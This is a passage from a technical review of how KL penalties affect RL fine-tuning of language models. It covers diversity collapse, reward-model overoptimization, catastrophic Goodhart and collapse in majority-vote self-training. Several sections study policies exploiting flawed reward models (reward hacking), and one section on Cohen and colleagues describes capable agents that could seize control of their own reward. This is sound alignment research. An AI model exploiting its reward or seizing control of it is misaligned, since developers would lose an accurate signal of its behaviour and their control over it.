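GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward instead. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), takes the responses in a batch whose reward is at least some threshold and picks the one that the reference policy finds most likely, called the anchor z. Every other response y above the threshold gets the reward

r(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)].

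A good response gets a larger bonus if it is rarer under the reference policy. Suppose two answers are both correct and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 90 and 10 percent. If β is 0.01, the rarer answer's reward rises from 1 to 1 + 0.01 × ln 9 = 1.022. This small change moves the optimum from 90/10 to 50/50.

In one test of diversity within a single prompt, Qwen2.5-3B had to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2. Either answer earned the same reward if the format was correct, so the ideal was an even split. With an ordinary penalty, all but one of the runs, across several values of β, ended up producing only one of the two numbers. With MARA, many runs produced both about equally often, with no loss of correctness.

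They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user conversations, using a reward model, and tested it on creative questions. RLOO in the table is an algorithm similar to GRPO. The last column counts functionally distinct responses to the same prompt.

| Model | Reward in training | Reward from a second model | Variety of word sequences | Semantic diversity | Distinct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.166 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
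| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.317 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.280 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.451 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.604 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Every trained model used more varied wording than the original, but semantic diversity fell in all of them, including both versions of MARA. The number of distinct responses has a standard error of about 0.25, so the reverse-KL version's 4.14 is not clearly better than the original model's 4.01. The evidence of an improvement is stronger for the forward-KL version, which also has the highest reward from the second reward model.

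In drug discovery, where a model proposes molecules under a fixed budget of evaluations, MARA increased the number of unique high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task and from 5,433 to 5,635 on another. It did not clearly increase the number of structurally different groups, which fell from 67 to 59 on the first task and rose from 35 to 36 on the second.

An even spread over good responses may also be the wrong goal for long texts. MARA's target gives every correct proof the same probability, and many more correct proofs are clumsy than clear, so most of the probability goes to clumsy ones. If the clearest proof in a batch has a reference log-probability of −40 and a rambling one has −140, then with β at 0.01 the rambling proof gets a bonus of 1, as much as the reward for being correct. The bonus applies only when the policy samples such a proof, so a short training run may never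 move the policy far toward rambling proofs.

### Diversity lost on the way to the optimum

In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, GX-Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the objective, regardless of the algorithm that optimizes it. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, also blame the objective, but they study the training dynamics rather than the optimum. They note that the loss of diversity after preference training is well documented, citing Slocum and colleagues (2025) among others, and they consider the usual explanations, poor exploration and weak regularization, incomplete.

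Their model treats each final outcome as a single choice and follows exact gradient ascent on the average reward. The odds of outcome i over outcome j then change according to

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j,

where p is an outcome's probability and a is its reward minus the average reward. Because the probability multiplies the update, the more common of two equally rewarded outcomes grows faster.

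Suppose a policy starts with 30 percent on one correct answer, 20 percent on another and 50 percent on a wrong one. Solving the equation without a penalty gives:

| Accuracy | Odds of the common correct answer over the rare one |
|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 1.5 to 1 |
| 90% | 2.2 to 1 |
| 99% | 4.8 to 1 |
| 99.99% | 38 to 1 |

Any mix of the two correct answers would earn the full reward, so a ratio of 38 to 1 scores no higher than any other. The imbalance comes entirely from the path training takes. In the example, the odds eventually grow only as the square root of training time, because *a* shrinks as accuracy improves. Sinha and colleagues overlook this shrinkage when they describe the divergence as exponential.

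Random sampling adds to the imbalance. Wang and colleagues prove that without a penalty, the policy's average divergence from an even mix of valid choices never falls, even after mistakes have disappeared. In their setup, any valid sample raises its own probability. If two valid nodes are at 50/50 and one update changes their log-odds by 1, the sampled node rises to 73.1 percent, so the policy is more likely to sample it again. The log-odds averaged over many runs stay at zero, but each run tends to favor one node. In GRPO this effect stops once every response in a group is correct, because subtracting the average reward leaves no learning signal, but it continues while some are wrong.

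A KL penalty counteracts both effects, though weakly. When the odds have reached 38 to 1 and the reference policy's odds are 1.5 to 1, the penalty makes the rarer answer's net reward higher than the common answer's by β ln(38/1.5), or about 3.2β. With β at 0.001, this is about 0.003, while a right answer earns 1 more than a wrong one. Exact updates would eventually restore the reference policy's ratio, but a real run may end long before then or stop sampling the rarer answer. This would explain why weaker penalties preserved fewer routes in Wang and colleagues' experiment, even though the formula gives the same ratio for every β.

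### Telling the two causes apart

When all correct responses earn the same reward, a researcher can test whether the diversity left after training reflects the optimum or the path training took. The researcher samples the reference policy and counts the correct responses. If they are split 80/20 between two answers, the optimum has the same split for any positive β. The researcher then trains with many random seeds. If the runs end near 80/20, the optimum explains the result. If they end well above 80 percent on the common answer, the training path has reduced diversity, and if some runs settle on the rarer answer, chance must have played a part.

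GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with the numbers 1 and 2 comes close to this design. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which was more likely under the base model, but some settled on 2. An optimum that keeps the reference policy's ratio always makes 1 more likely than 2, so training must have moved those runs away from that optimum.

MARA's success in the same experiment suggests that the optimum matters too. Combined with the KL penalty, MARA's bonus cancels the reference probability of each good answer and leaves a term that works like an entropy bonus. This term pulls the policy towards 50/50 about as strongly as the ordinary penalty pulls it towards the reference ratio, since both pulls are proportional to β. If a weak pull were the whole problem, MARA should have failed at the same values of β. The optimum and the weak pull therefore both seem to contribute, and the optimum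 matters more when the base model is already lopsided.

Another possible cause is that the network cannot represent the optimal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the ideal for a correct-or-incorrect reward, the reference policy restricted to correct responses, may be out of reach for a model that writes one token at a time. Training then has to choose among imperfect policies. Suppose a varied policy is correct 95 percent of the time with a KL divergence of 1 from the reference, and a narrow one is correct 99 percent of the time with a divergence of 5. Their penalized scores are:

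| β | Varied policy | Narrow policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.850 | 0.490 |
| 0.01 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| 0.001 | 0.949 | 0.985 |

Below β = 0.01, the narrow policy scores higher under the objective, although a varied and fully correct policy would score higher still if the network could represent it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* presents this as a qualitative prediction. One test would be to train a copy of the model directly on the filtered 80/20 sample. If the copy reproduces the split while staying fully correct, the network can represent the optimum. Continuing from there with penalized reinforcement learning would then show whether the updates move the copy away from that optimum.

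### A correction that depends on stop-gradient

Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling, which divides each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of that outcome to remove the probability from the update. The policy then stops changing when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward.

Their version of GRPO estimates the probabilities from frequencies in the group. If eight correct responses contain six 1s and two 2s, ordinary GRPO gives all of them a weight of zero. Dividing the rewards by the frequencies, 0.75 and 0.25, changes them to 1.33 and 4. After the usual normalization, each 1 gets a weight of −0.58 and each 2 gets +1.73, so the update makes 2 more common.

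The method works only because it blocks a gradient. Written out, the scaled objective is

Σ_o p(o) × r(o)/p(o) = Σ_o r(o),

which doesn't depend on the policy as long as every outcome has some probability. Its full gradient is zero. Sinha and colleagues treat the p(o) in the denominator as a constant, and the remaining part of the gradient is r(i) − p(i) Σ r for the logit of outcome i. As in SimSiam, stop-gradient makes the update depart from the gradient of the stated objective. Here, however, the resulting update is the exact gradient of another objective, Σ r(o) log p(o), which falls without limit if the policy drops any rewarded outcome. Collapse is therefore not optimal for the objective that training actually follows.

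Inverse probability scaling was tested on a grid with several equally rewarded regions, using the distance between the policy's distribution over final positions and one proportional to reward. In two dimensions, the distance was 0.028 for GRPO, which settled on a single region, and 0.003 with inverse probability scaling. In four dimensions, the improvement was smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. All the methods had an entropy bonus, so the bonus alone did not prevent GRPO's collapse. The comparison doesn't show how a KL penalty to a pretrained model would have performed.

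The correction also requires the program to detect when two responses have the same outcome. This is easy for integers and grid positions. But if eight poems all differ in wording and the program counts each as a separate outcome, every outcome has a frequency of one in eight. The scaling then multiplies all the rewards by the same number, which GRPO's normalization cancels.

The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* proposes a different change to the updates, called ACTDE. Under ACTDE, an action can receive only a finite amount of reinforcement, because the updates fall to zero once the estimates of future reward are consistent with each other. In ordinary training without a penalty, a correct answer can keep gaining probability as long as the policy still makes mistakes.

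## How far the penalty limits overoptimization of a flawed reward

Learned reward models score some responses wrongly, and a KL penalty is usually meant to keep the policy close to responses that the reward model can score accurately. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that reward hacking worsens as the policy drifts from the reward model's training data. Several experiments confirm that distance from the starting model predicts overoptimization. It is less certain that penalizing this distance gives a better model than stopping training sooner.

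### A reward model in place of human judges

Measuring overoptimization requires many human ratings throughout training, which is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead uses a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao et al. trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then trained policies against the proxies and recorded both the proxy and gold scores. Because the gold model defines quality in this experiment, they could measure the proxies' errors exactly.

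The proxy score kept rising with distance from the starting model, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref), the curve that fitted reinforcement learning was

R(d) = d (a − b ln d),

where R is the gain in gold reward, in standard deviations, and a and b are fitted constants (b has nothing to do with the penalty coefficient β). The peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gain equals b·d. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the curve gives:

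| KL from the starting model | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 60 | 1.40 |
| 148 | 0 |

At a KL of 148, the policy is no better than the initial policy, although its proxy score is the highest yet. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b and nearly the same a. Reducing b to 0.35 in the example moves the peak to a KL of 41 and raises its height to 2.24. Policy size mattered less, and policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL.

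Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. For this method, the curve was d(a − bd). They chose this form from results with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL budget that suits one method may be wrong for the other.

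All the reinforcement learning runs behind these curves had β set to zero. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied β and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, which they compare to early stopping. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the two scores.

The optimal policy π\* under the penalty has the highest proxy reward of any policy at the same KL from the reference model, since a policy with a higher proxy reward at that KL would also have a higher penalized score. The penalty therefore makes training gain more proxy reward for a given KL, including reward that comes from the proxy's mistakes.

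Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO already limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version, and this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit KL penalty, though they could not explain why. Their experiment also used GPT-3 models and a single set of tasks.

### Later tests of the curve

Direct preference methods such as DPO have no separate reward model to exploit, but they also overoptimize. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β, and GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones. As the KL grew, the win rate rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted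 this pattern well, but a quadratic in d fitted it about equally well. Many runs with a weak penalty reached their highest win rate after only a quarter of the first pass through the data.

IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, stayed closer to the reference model and overoptimized less. The 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Longer responses are a common way to exploit a preference dataset, but penalizing length did not eliminate overoptimization.

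In these methods β controls the KL only indirectly, because the loss compares only the responses in the dataset. Suppose the reference gives three responses equal probability, and the dataset contains one vote for the first over the second and one for the reverse. DPO's loss is the same for a policy with probabilities of 49.5, 49.5 and 1 percent as for one with 0.5, 0.5 and 99 percent. An explicit KL penalty would be larger for the second policy, whose divergence from the reference is 1.04, compared with 0.36 for the first. Rafailov and colleagues show in small simulations that DPO, IPO and SLiC all shift probability to sequences outside the data.

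In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study how much KL a given amount of preference data can support. They model the rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a KL budget K and any t > 0, the average gain in reward is at most K/t + tσ²/2. Minimizing this bound over t gives σ√(2K), which explains why reward at first grows with the square root of KL.

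The data impose a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which only a fraction p may be relevant to a given prompt, and the policy has learned nothing about the others. Together the limits are

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

If p is 0.01, 600 comparisons can support a budget of about 2.6 and a gain of at most 2.3σ. With 300,000 comparisons, 500 times as many, the budget rises only to 8.7 and the maximum gain to 4.2σ. A larger budget can't improve the true reward beyond that limit, but it lets the policy exploit errors in the proxy.

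Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The best gold reward grew roughly with √(ln M), as predicted. For the smallest proxy, ln M fit about as well (it explained 99.0 percent of the variation, and √(ln M) explained 99.2), but √(ln M) fit better for the larger proxies. The study did not train a policy. It used best-of-n and a reweighted sample that approximates π\*, so it supports the idea of a data-dependent budget but doesn't show how a training run would use that budget.

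### A rare response with a huge error

A KL budget limits the average error only if very large errors are rare enough. Suppose a reward model overrates one response by 10,000, and the reference policy gives that response once in a million times. A policy that gives it once in a thousand times, and otherwise behaves like the reference, has an average reward about 10 higher. Its KL from the reference is

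0.001 · ln(0.001/0.000001) + 0.999 · ln(0.999/0.999999) ≈ 0.006.

When rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same KL budget can raise the average reward by at most √(2 × 0.006), or about 0.11. Making the flawed response more likely therefore raises the reward with by far the least KL divergence, and the policy's other responses are no better than before.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. They prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL from the reference policy. If V is light-tailed, the average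 true value of these policies gets no better than the reference policy's as the KL approaches zero. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The construction raises the chance of an error above a threshold t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average reward when t is large. The table uses c = 10 and compares a heavy tail, where the reference model's chance of an error above t is 1/t³, with a light tail, where it is e^(−t).

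| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | KL with the heavy tail | KL with the light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.151 | 9.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 9.99 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.00 |

With the heavy tail, the KL penalty for the same increase in reward falls almost to zero as the errors become larger and rarer, while with the light tail it stays at about 10.

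These policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think catastrophic Goodhart is likely when training holds the KL at a fixed target. To raise the reward further at the same KL, the policy has to make its exploits more extreme while either exploiting less often or letting the quality of its other responses fall. Once the reward is large, letting quality fall raises the reward much more than exploiting less often. A bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but clipping the reward to bound it can misstate the goal. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards could get the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one, so it would have no reason to prefer the smaller loss.

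### When a weaker penalty helps

With light-tailed errors, the result can reverse. Kwa and colleagues prove that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the true value of π\* grows without bound as β approaches zero. For example, if both are normal with mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, the optimal policy's average true value and average error are both 1/β. Weakening the penalty in this case always raises the true value, which accounts for half of any gain in the learned reward.

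Independence is a demanding condition. Suppose V is normal with variance 1, and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1 and are zero otherwise. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But a score above 6 requires either V above 6, which occurs about once in a billion responses, or an error of at least 5 on an ordinary response. The second is far more common, so selecting the highest scores selects ordinary responses.

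Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found mostly light ones. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, would score too highly. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for normal responses, and had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the language model. A policy that produced this sequence 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the language model, and its average reward would be only about 0.02 higher. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, but it found no sign that catastrophic Goodhart affects these models.

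If so, heavy tails probably don't explain the falling gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the proxy's errors there depend on the quality of the response, because responses that exploit the proxy have features that make them worse. Gao and colleagues also suspect that the proxies fail on unfamiliar responses. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better and then overrate extremely long ones.

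### Penalizing the χ² divergence instead

The χ² divergence penalizes large increases in a rare response's probability more heavily than KL does. It equals

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y [π(y) − π_ref(y)]² / π_ref(y).

Moving from the reference policy to π can raise the reward's average error by at most σ_X √χ², by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Here σ_X is the standard deviation of the error under the reference policy, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence of π from the reference policy. The bound holds even for heavy-tailed errors, provided their variance under the reference policy is finite.

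In the example with the one-in-a-million response, σ_X is 10. Raising the response's probability to one in a thousand gives a χ² of about 1, compared with a KL of 0.006, and the bound correctly allows an increase of 10. If every other response scores 0 and the coefficient is 1, the optimal policy under a χ² penalty gives the flawed response 0.5 percent of the time. Under a KL penalty with the same coefficient, the optimal policy gives it almost always, because the penalty for always giving it is only ln 1,000,000, or 13.8.

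However, the χ² penalty discourages rare correct answers as strongly as rare mistakes. Raising the probability of a correct answer from one in a million to one in two gives a χ² of about 250,000 but a KL of only 6.2. The penalty is therefore better suited to a capable reference policy with an unreliable reward than to a difficult problem with a trustworthy checker. The χ² term in Kimi's updates doesn't provide this bound, because it measures distance from the previous policy rather than the original model.

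For agents that act over many steps, a KL penalty on the choice of actions can be ineffective, according to work by Laidlaw and colleagues that Kwa and colleagues cite. A small change in steering, for example, can put a car in a very different place. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed comparing the situations that the policies reach instead. Kwa and colleagues add that even then, a KL penalty is still vulnerable to heavy-tailed reward errors.

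### Staying close to a model that only predicts

A KL budget can fail because of the reference policy itself. A pretrained model predicts what people would write, and because it can't be certain, it has to give some probability to things they would never write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that reinforcement learning can exploit this uncertainty.

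A policy can be close to a model that imitates a trusted person without being close to the person. Suppose the person never takes a certain harmful action, and the model gives it a probability of 1 percent. The KL of the person from the model is only 0.01, so the model is a good imitation. A policy identical to the model has a KL of zero from the model but an infinite KL from the person, because it sometimes takes the action that the person never takes.

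The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about the person and gives shorter programs more weight. For each hypothesis, it also considers a variant in which the person behaves the same way until some new event occurs, then pursues maximum reward. Data from before the event can't distinguish the two, so the variant doesn't become less probable relative to the original hypothesis.

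If describing the event and the reward-seeking behavior takes 20 extra bits, the variant starts with about one millionth of the original hypothesis's weight. A policy that follows the variant after the event then has a total KL of at most about 20 ln 2, or 13.9 nats, however many actions it takes. More training data doesn't help much, because simple events that have never happened before remain possible.

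The argument matters for safety only if near-maximal reward is dangerous, which Cohen and colleagues assume for capable agents that could seize control of their own reward. The theorem also describes an idealized predictor. In an experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained a policy with a KL penalty to Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. They found that Mixtral tended not to rule out simple behaviors and that the policy exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and note that it doesn't test whether near-optimal behavior is simple.

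One proposed remedy is a reference policy that asks for help when it is uncertain, instead of spreading probability over everything the person it imitates might do. No practical version exists yet. Replacing KL with total variation distance would be worse, even if the reference policy imitated the person perfectly, because a limit of 0.01 would let the trained policy take any action 1 percent of the time.

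### Reasoning models trained without the penalty

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all leading language models used KL regularization to a base policy. Many published recipes for reasoning models have since dropped it. DAPO, a 2025 modification of GRPO, has no KL penalty, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists GLM-4.5 and Olmo among the 2025 projects that omitted it. DeepSeek-R1 kept a small penalty (β = 0.001).

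Lambert explains more generally that rewards are much less prone to overoptimization when a program can check the answer than when they come from a learned reward model. The penalty then has less to protect against and may only slow learning, which is what concerned GLM-5's developers.

Removing the penalty doesn't necessarily make the policy drift without limit. Lambert shows logs from a run that trained OLMo-2-7B with β at zero for about a million episodes. The reward climbed while the KL from the starting model rose and then fluctuated, which he considers healthy. He also cites Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning on a policy's own samples tends to reach solutions close in KL to the original model, even without a penalty. In their experiments, KL(π_ref ‖ π), measured on the new task, accounted for 96 percent of the variation in how much the model forgot its earlier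 abilities.

The penalty is most worth keeping when the reward comes from a learned model or training is unstable. In TMax, a small penalty made breakdowns less severe but also lowered reward somewhat, and Shah and colleagues found that the penalty could keep training on outdated responses stable. The penalty can provide both benefits without correcting the reward.

### When training accuracy rises and test accuracy falls

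Overoptimization can also occur when every reward is correct. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO on problems with known answers. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, but accuracy on AIME24, a set of competition problems, eventually declined. They suggest that the policy came to rely on shortcuts that worked for the training problems but not new ones.

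They then went back to the checkpoint with the best AIME24 score, used it as the reference policy, and continued training with different penalties. With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, accuracy still declined, but later. With β at 1, it was stable but hardly improved. Using the original base model as the reference instead made performance deteriorate rapidly. Some of the decline may be due to chance, since the researchers chose the checkpoint for its high score on the same test.

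Huang and colleagues blame the direction of the divergence. Suppose the reference policy uses four methods equally often, and training raises one to 99.97 percent and lowers the others to 0.01 percent each. The reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is then 1.38, while the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), is 5.52. In their runs, the reverse KL fell sharply as β increased, but the forward KL fell much more slowly, which suggests the policy was still losing methods that the reference used.

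This explanation doesn't fully fit their main runs, which put K3 in the loss. Tang and Munos showed that this gives the gradient of the forward KL on average. Runs with K2, which does follow the reverse KL, had the same problem. Both estimates use only responses that the policy samples, so neither can restore a method the policy no longer samples. That limitation may matter more than the direction of the divergence.

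ARMOR adds one correct response from the reference policy to each group, so a method that the policy has nearly stopped using can still appear in the training data and earn a reward. Huang and colleagues discard incorrect reference responses because they found that these made training less stable.

ARMOR also replaces the KL penalty with a mixture of the policy and the reference, απ + (1 − α)π_ref, in the ratio that the algorithm clips. For a token in a correct response, the policy's probability can then rise to

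(1 + ε)π_old + ε[(1 − α)/α]π_ref

before clipping stops the update. With ε = 0.2 and α = 0.8, a token at 1 percent in the sampling policy and 40 percent in the reference can rise to 3.2 percent instead of 1.2 percent. The policy can therefore return more quickly to something that the reference does often.

Huang and colleagues report that ARMOR prevented the decline and let accuracy keep improving with two base models and two training algorithms. ARMOR also resets its reference periodically, so the reference samples preserve what a recent version of the model could do, but not necessarily what the original could.

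### Early stopping or a different policy

Under idealized updates, a KL penalty and early stopping produce the same set of policies. Mirror descent with small steps passes through the optimal policies for smaller and smaller values of β, as repeated resets do, so stopping it early amounts to choosing a larger β. True quality at a given KL is therefore the same with either method, even when the reward is flawed. PPO's restrained updates may be close enough to these steps to explain why Gao and colleagues found the penalty no more useful than early stopping.

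Ordinary policy gradients take a different path, because they favor responses that are already common. In the earlier example with two correct answers, training without a penalty raised the odds of the common one over the rarer one from 1.5:1 to 4.8:1 by the time accuracy reached 99 percent. The penalized optimum with the same accuracy, at β of about 0.22, keeps the odds at 1.5:1. If the common answer comes from a shortcut that fails on new problems, and the rarer one from a sound method, the penalized policy would do better on new problems.

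The penalty provides this benefit only if it is strong enough to act before the run ends and the policy still samples the sound method. At β = 0.001, it is probably too weak to stop training early or preserve the sound method, although it may still steady the updates.

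## When the model's own answers supply the reward

Label-free reinforcement learning is the form of language model training most similar to joint-embedding learning, because both reward only agreement. The usual method, majority voting, rewards each response whose final answer is the most common among the samples. As in BYOL, a constant output gets the best possible score. If a KL penalty to a frozen reference policy can serve the same purpose as a target network, the effect should be visible in majority voting.

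### From useful labels to a constant answer

Majority voting improves models at first because a capable model's most common answer is often right even when many of its samples are wrong. If 60 percent of the responses to a problem are right and the rest agree on one wrong answer, the majority of three samples is right 65 percent of the time, and the majority of seven is right 71 percent.

The improvement doesn't last. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, used majority voting to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on 7,500 competition problems. Over the last 50 steps of training, nearly all of its final answers were 1. Accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 percent, which is about the share of problems whose answer is 1. Meanwhile the average reward, which includes a point for correct formatting, rose from 1.35 to almost 2.

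The rest of the model's abilities can survive this. Zhang and colleagues, who developed Co-rewarding, tested Qwen3-4B-Base before and after its answers collapsed under majority voting:

| Test | Before collapse | After collapse |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 73.4% | 2.8% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 64.1% | 4.9% |
| CRUX (predicting what code does) | 53.0% | 52.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (questions from 14 subjects) | 51.1% | 50.2% |

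The damage is mostly confined to the boxed final answer, which the last two tests don't use. Rewarding confidence does more harm. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded low entropy instead of agreement, the model collapsed into repeating the same few tokens on every task, which also cut its CRUX score from 50.8 to 31.8 percent.

Wrong labels seem to drive the collapse. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on majority-vote labels. Accuracy rose and then fell sharply, and the labels were getting worse before it fell. When they left out every problem whose majority answer was wrong, training stayed stable. With those problems removed, a constant answer earns a reward only where it is correct. Rewarding agreement therefore doesn't always end in collapse, though this filtering isn't a practical remedy because it requires the true answers.

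The number of problems also matters. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) cites He and colleagues, who found that label-free training was stable with 128 problems or fewer, while runs with 512 or more consistently showed reward hacking. It also cites Shafayat and colleagues (2025), who saw policies end up giving the same answer to every problem. A theory that treats each problem separately can't explain either finding, since it gives no reason for different problems to end at the same answer.

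### Why stop-gradient doesn't prevent it

In SimSiam, stop-gradient keeps the loss from changing the target to fit the prediction. Majority voting doesn't need a stop-gradient for this, because a policy gradient multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by its reward and never differentiates the reward. The update therefore already treats the majority answer as a constant, but the policy still collapses.

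Ding's model shows how. Suppose a problem has two possible answers, A and B, and let p be the probability of A and z its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The program samples three answers. A sampled A matches the majority unless both other votes are B, so its chance of a reward is 1 − (1 − p)². A sampled B has a chance of 1 − p². The average update to z is p(1 − p) times the difference between these two chances:

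F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

At p = 0.6 this drift is +0.048, and at p = 0.4 it is −0.048. On each problem, the model moves towards whichever answer is already more common, right or wrong, and the drift shrinks as that answer's probability approaches 1. With three votes, GRPO's normalization only multiplies the drift by √2.

A short calculation that isn't in Ding's paper shows why blocking the gradient makes no difference. With three votes, the average share of answers that match the majority is 1 − p(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to z is p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which equals the drift, so the update follows the true gradient of agreement. The update leaves out each vote's effect on the rewards of the other responses, but that effect averages to zero. This holds for two answers and any odd number of votes.

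Without its predictor, SimSiam is in the same position as majority voting and also collapses. In both cases, every output is judged once and used once as part of the standard, so treating the standard as a constant removes nothing important. SimSiam's predictor breaks this symmetry, but majority voting has no equivalent.

### A parameter that many problems share

So far, each problem would settle on its own favourite answer. Ding adds a parameter v that all N problems share, so that problem i has log-odds

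z_i = u_i + λv.

Here u_i belongs to problem i alone, and λ is the strength of the shared influence. In a language model, v could be a preference for short answers or for a particular number. If η is the learning rate and ⟨F⟩ is the average drift over all problems, the log-odds change at the rate

(η/N) F(z_i) + ηλ²⟨F⟩.

Adding problems shrinks the first term, because each problem appears in fewer updates, but it doesn't shrink the second, because every problem moves the shared parameter.

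Suppose half of the problems start at 60 percent A and half at 40 percent. Their drifts cancel, so ⟨F⟩ is zero and v does not change. If random sampling then pushes all the log-odds up by 0.2, the drifts become +0.067 and −0.025, averaging +0.021, and the shared parameter moves further towards A. If the problems had started at 90 and 10 percent, the same push would give an average of −0.008 and training would undo it. Ding shows that a small shared push grows when the problems are between about 21 and 79 percent, and shrinks outside that range.

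Training is thus a race. If the problems become certain of their own answers soon enough, the shared push dies away. If they take too long, it grows until it carries every problem to the same answer. More problems mean slower progress on each one, which gives the push more time. The critical number is approximately

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F\*/F(a)]),

where δ is the size of the initial random push, a is the problems' initial log-odds (ignoring the sign), and F\* is 0.096, the largest drift a problem can have. Ding's simulations agreed with this well. With λ = 0.1 and problems starting at 62 percent for their favourite answer, half of the runs collapsed at about 536 problems. Halving λ raised the critical number about 4.7 times. The figure of 536 is close to the sizes in He and colleagues' experiments, but Ding chose λ freely, so the match is a coincidence.

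Ding also trained a small transformer to judge whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. A second version subtracts the network's output for the same digits with the two halves swapped, which cancels anything that moves all answers the same way. This version never collapsed until Ding added a shared bias back, and nearly every run collapsed once the bias was strong enough. These results are good evidence for the mechanism, but the theory's numerical predictions for the transformer were much weaker. The best of them matched the outcome in 71 percent of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. In one setting, 17 of 42 runs collapsed even though the theory put almost no problems in the unstable range.

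### Adding a KL penalty to Ding's model

Ding's model has no KL penalty, so the calculations here are an extension of it and not results from the paper. If z₀ is the reference policy's log-odds, the penalty's gradient with respect to z is p(1 − p)(z − z₀), and the drift becomes

p(1 − p) [(2p − 1) − β(z − z₀)].

If the reference policy is split 50/50, then z₀ = 0, and the trained policy can settle away from 50/50 only where 2p − 1 = βz. Near z = 0, 2p − 1 is about z/2, so this is possible only if β is below 1/2. A stronger penalty keeps the policy at 50/50. With β at 0.4, the policy ends at about 86 percent for one answer or the other, and with β at 0.1, at 99.995 percent. The threshold for β changes to about 0.7 with GRPO's normalization, and to about 0.94 with seven votes and no normalization.

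The penalty can't correct a wrong majority. The table shows where training settles when the correct answer starts at 38 percent (z₀ = −0.5). It covers the KL penalty in the objective and the common K3 estimate in the loss, which actually follows the forward KL.

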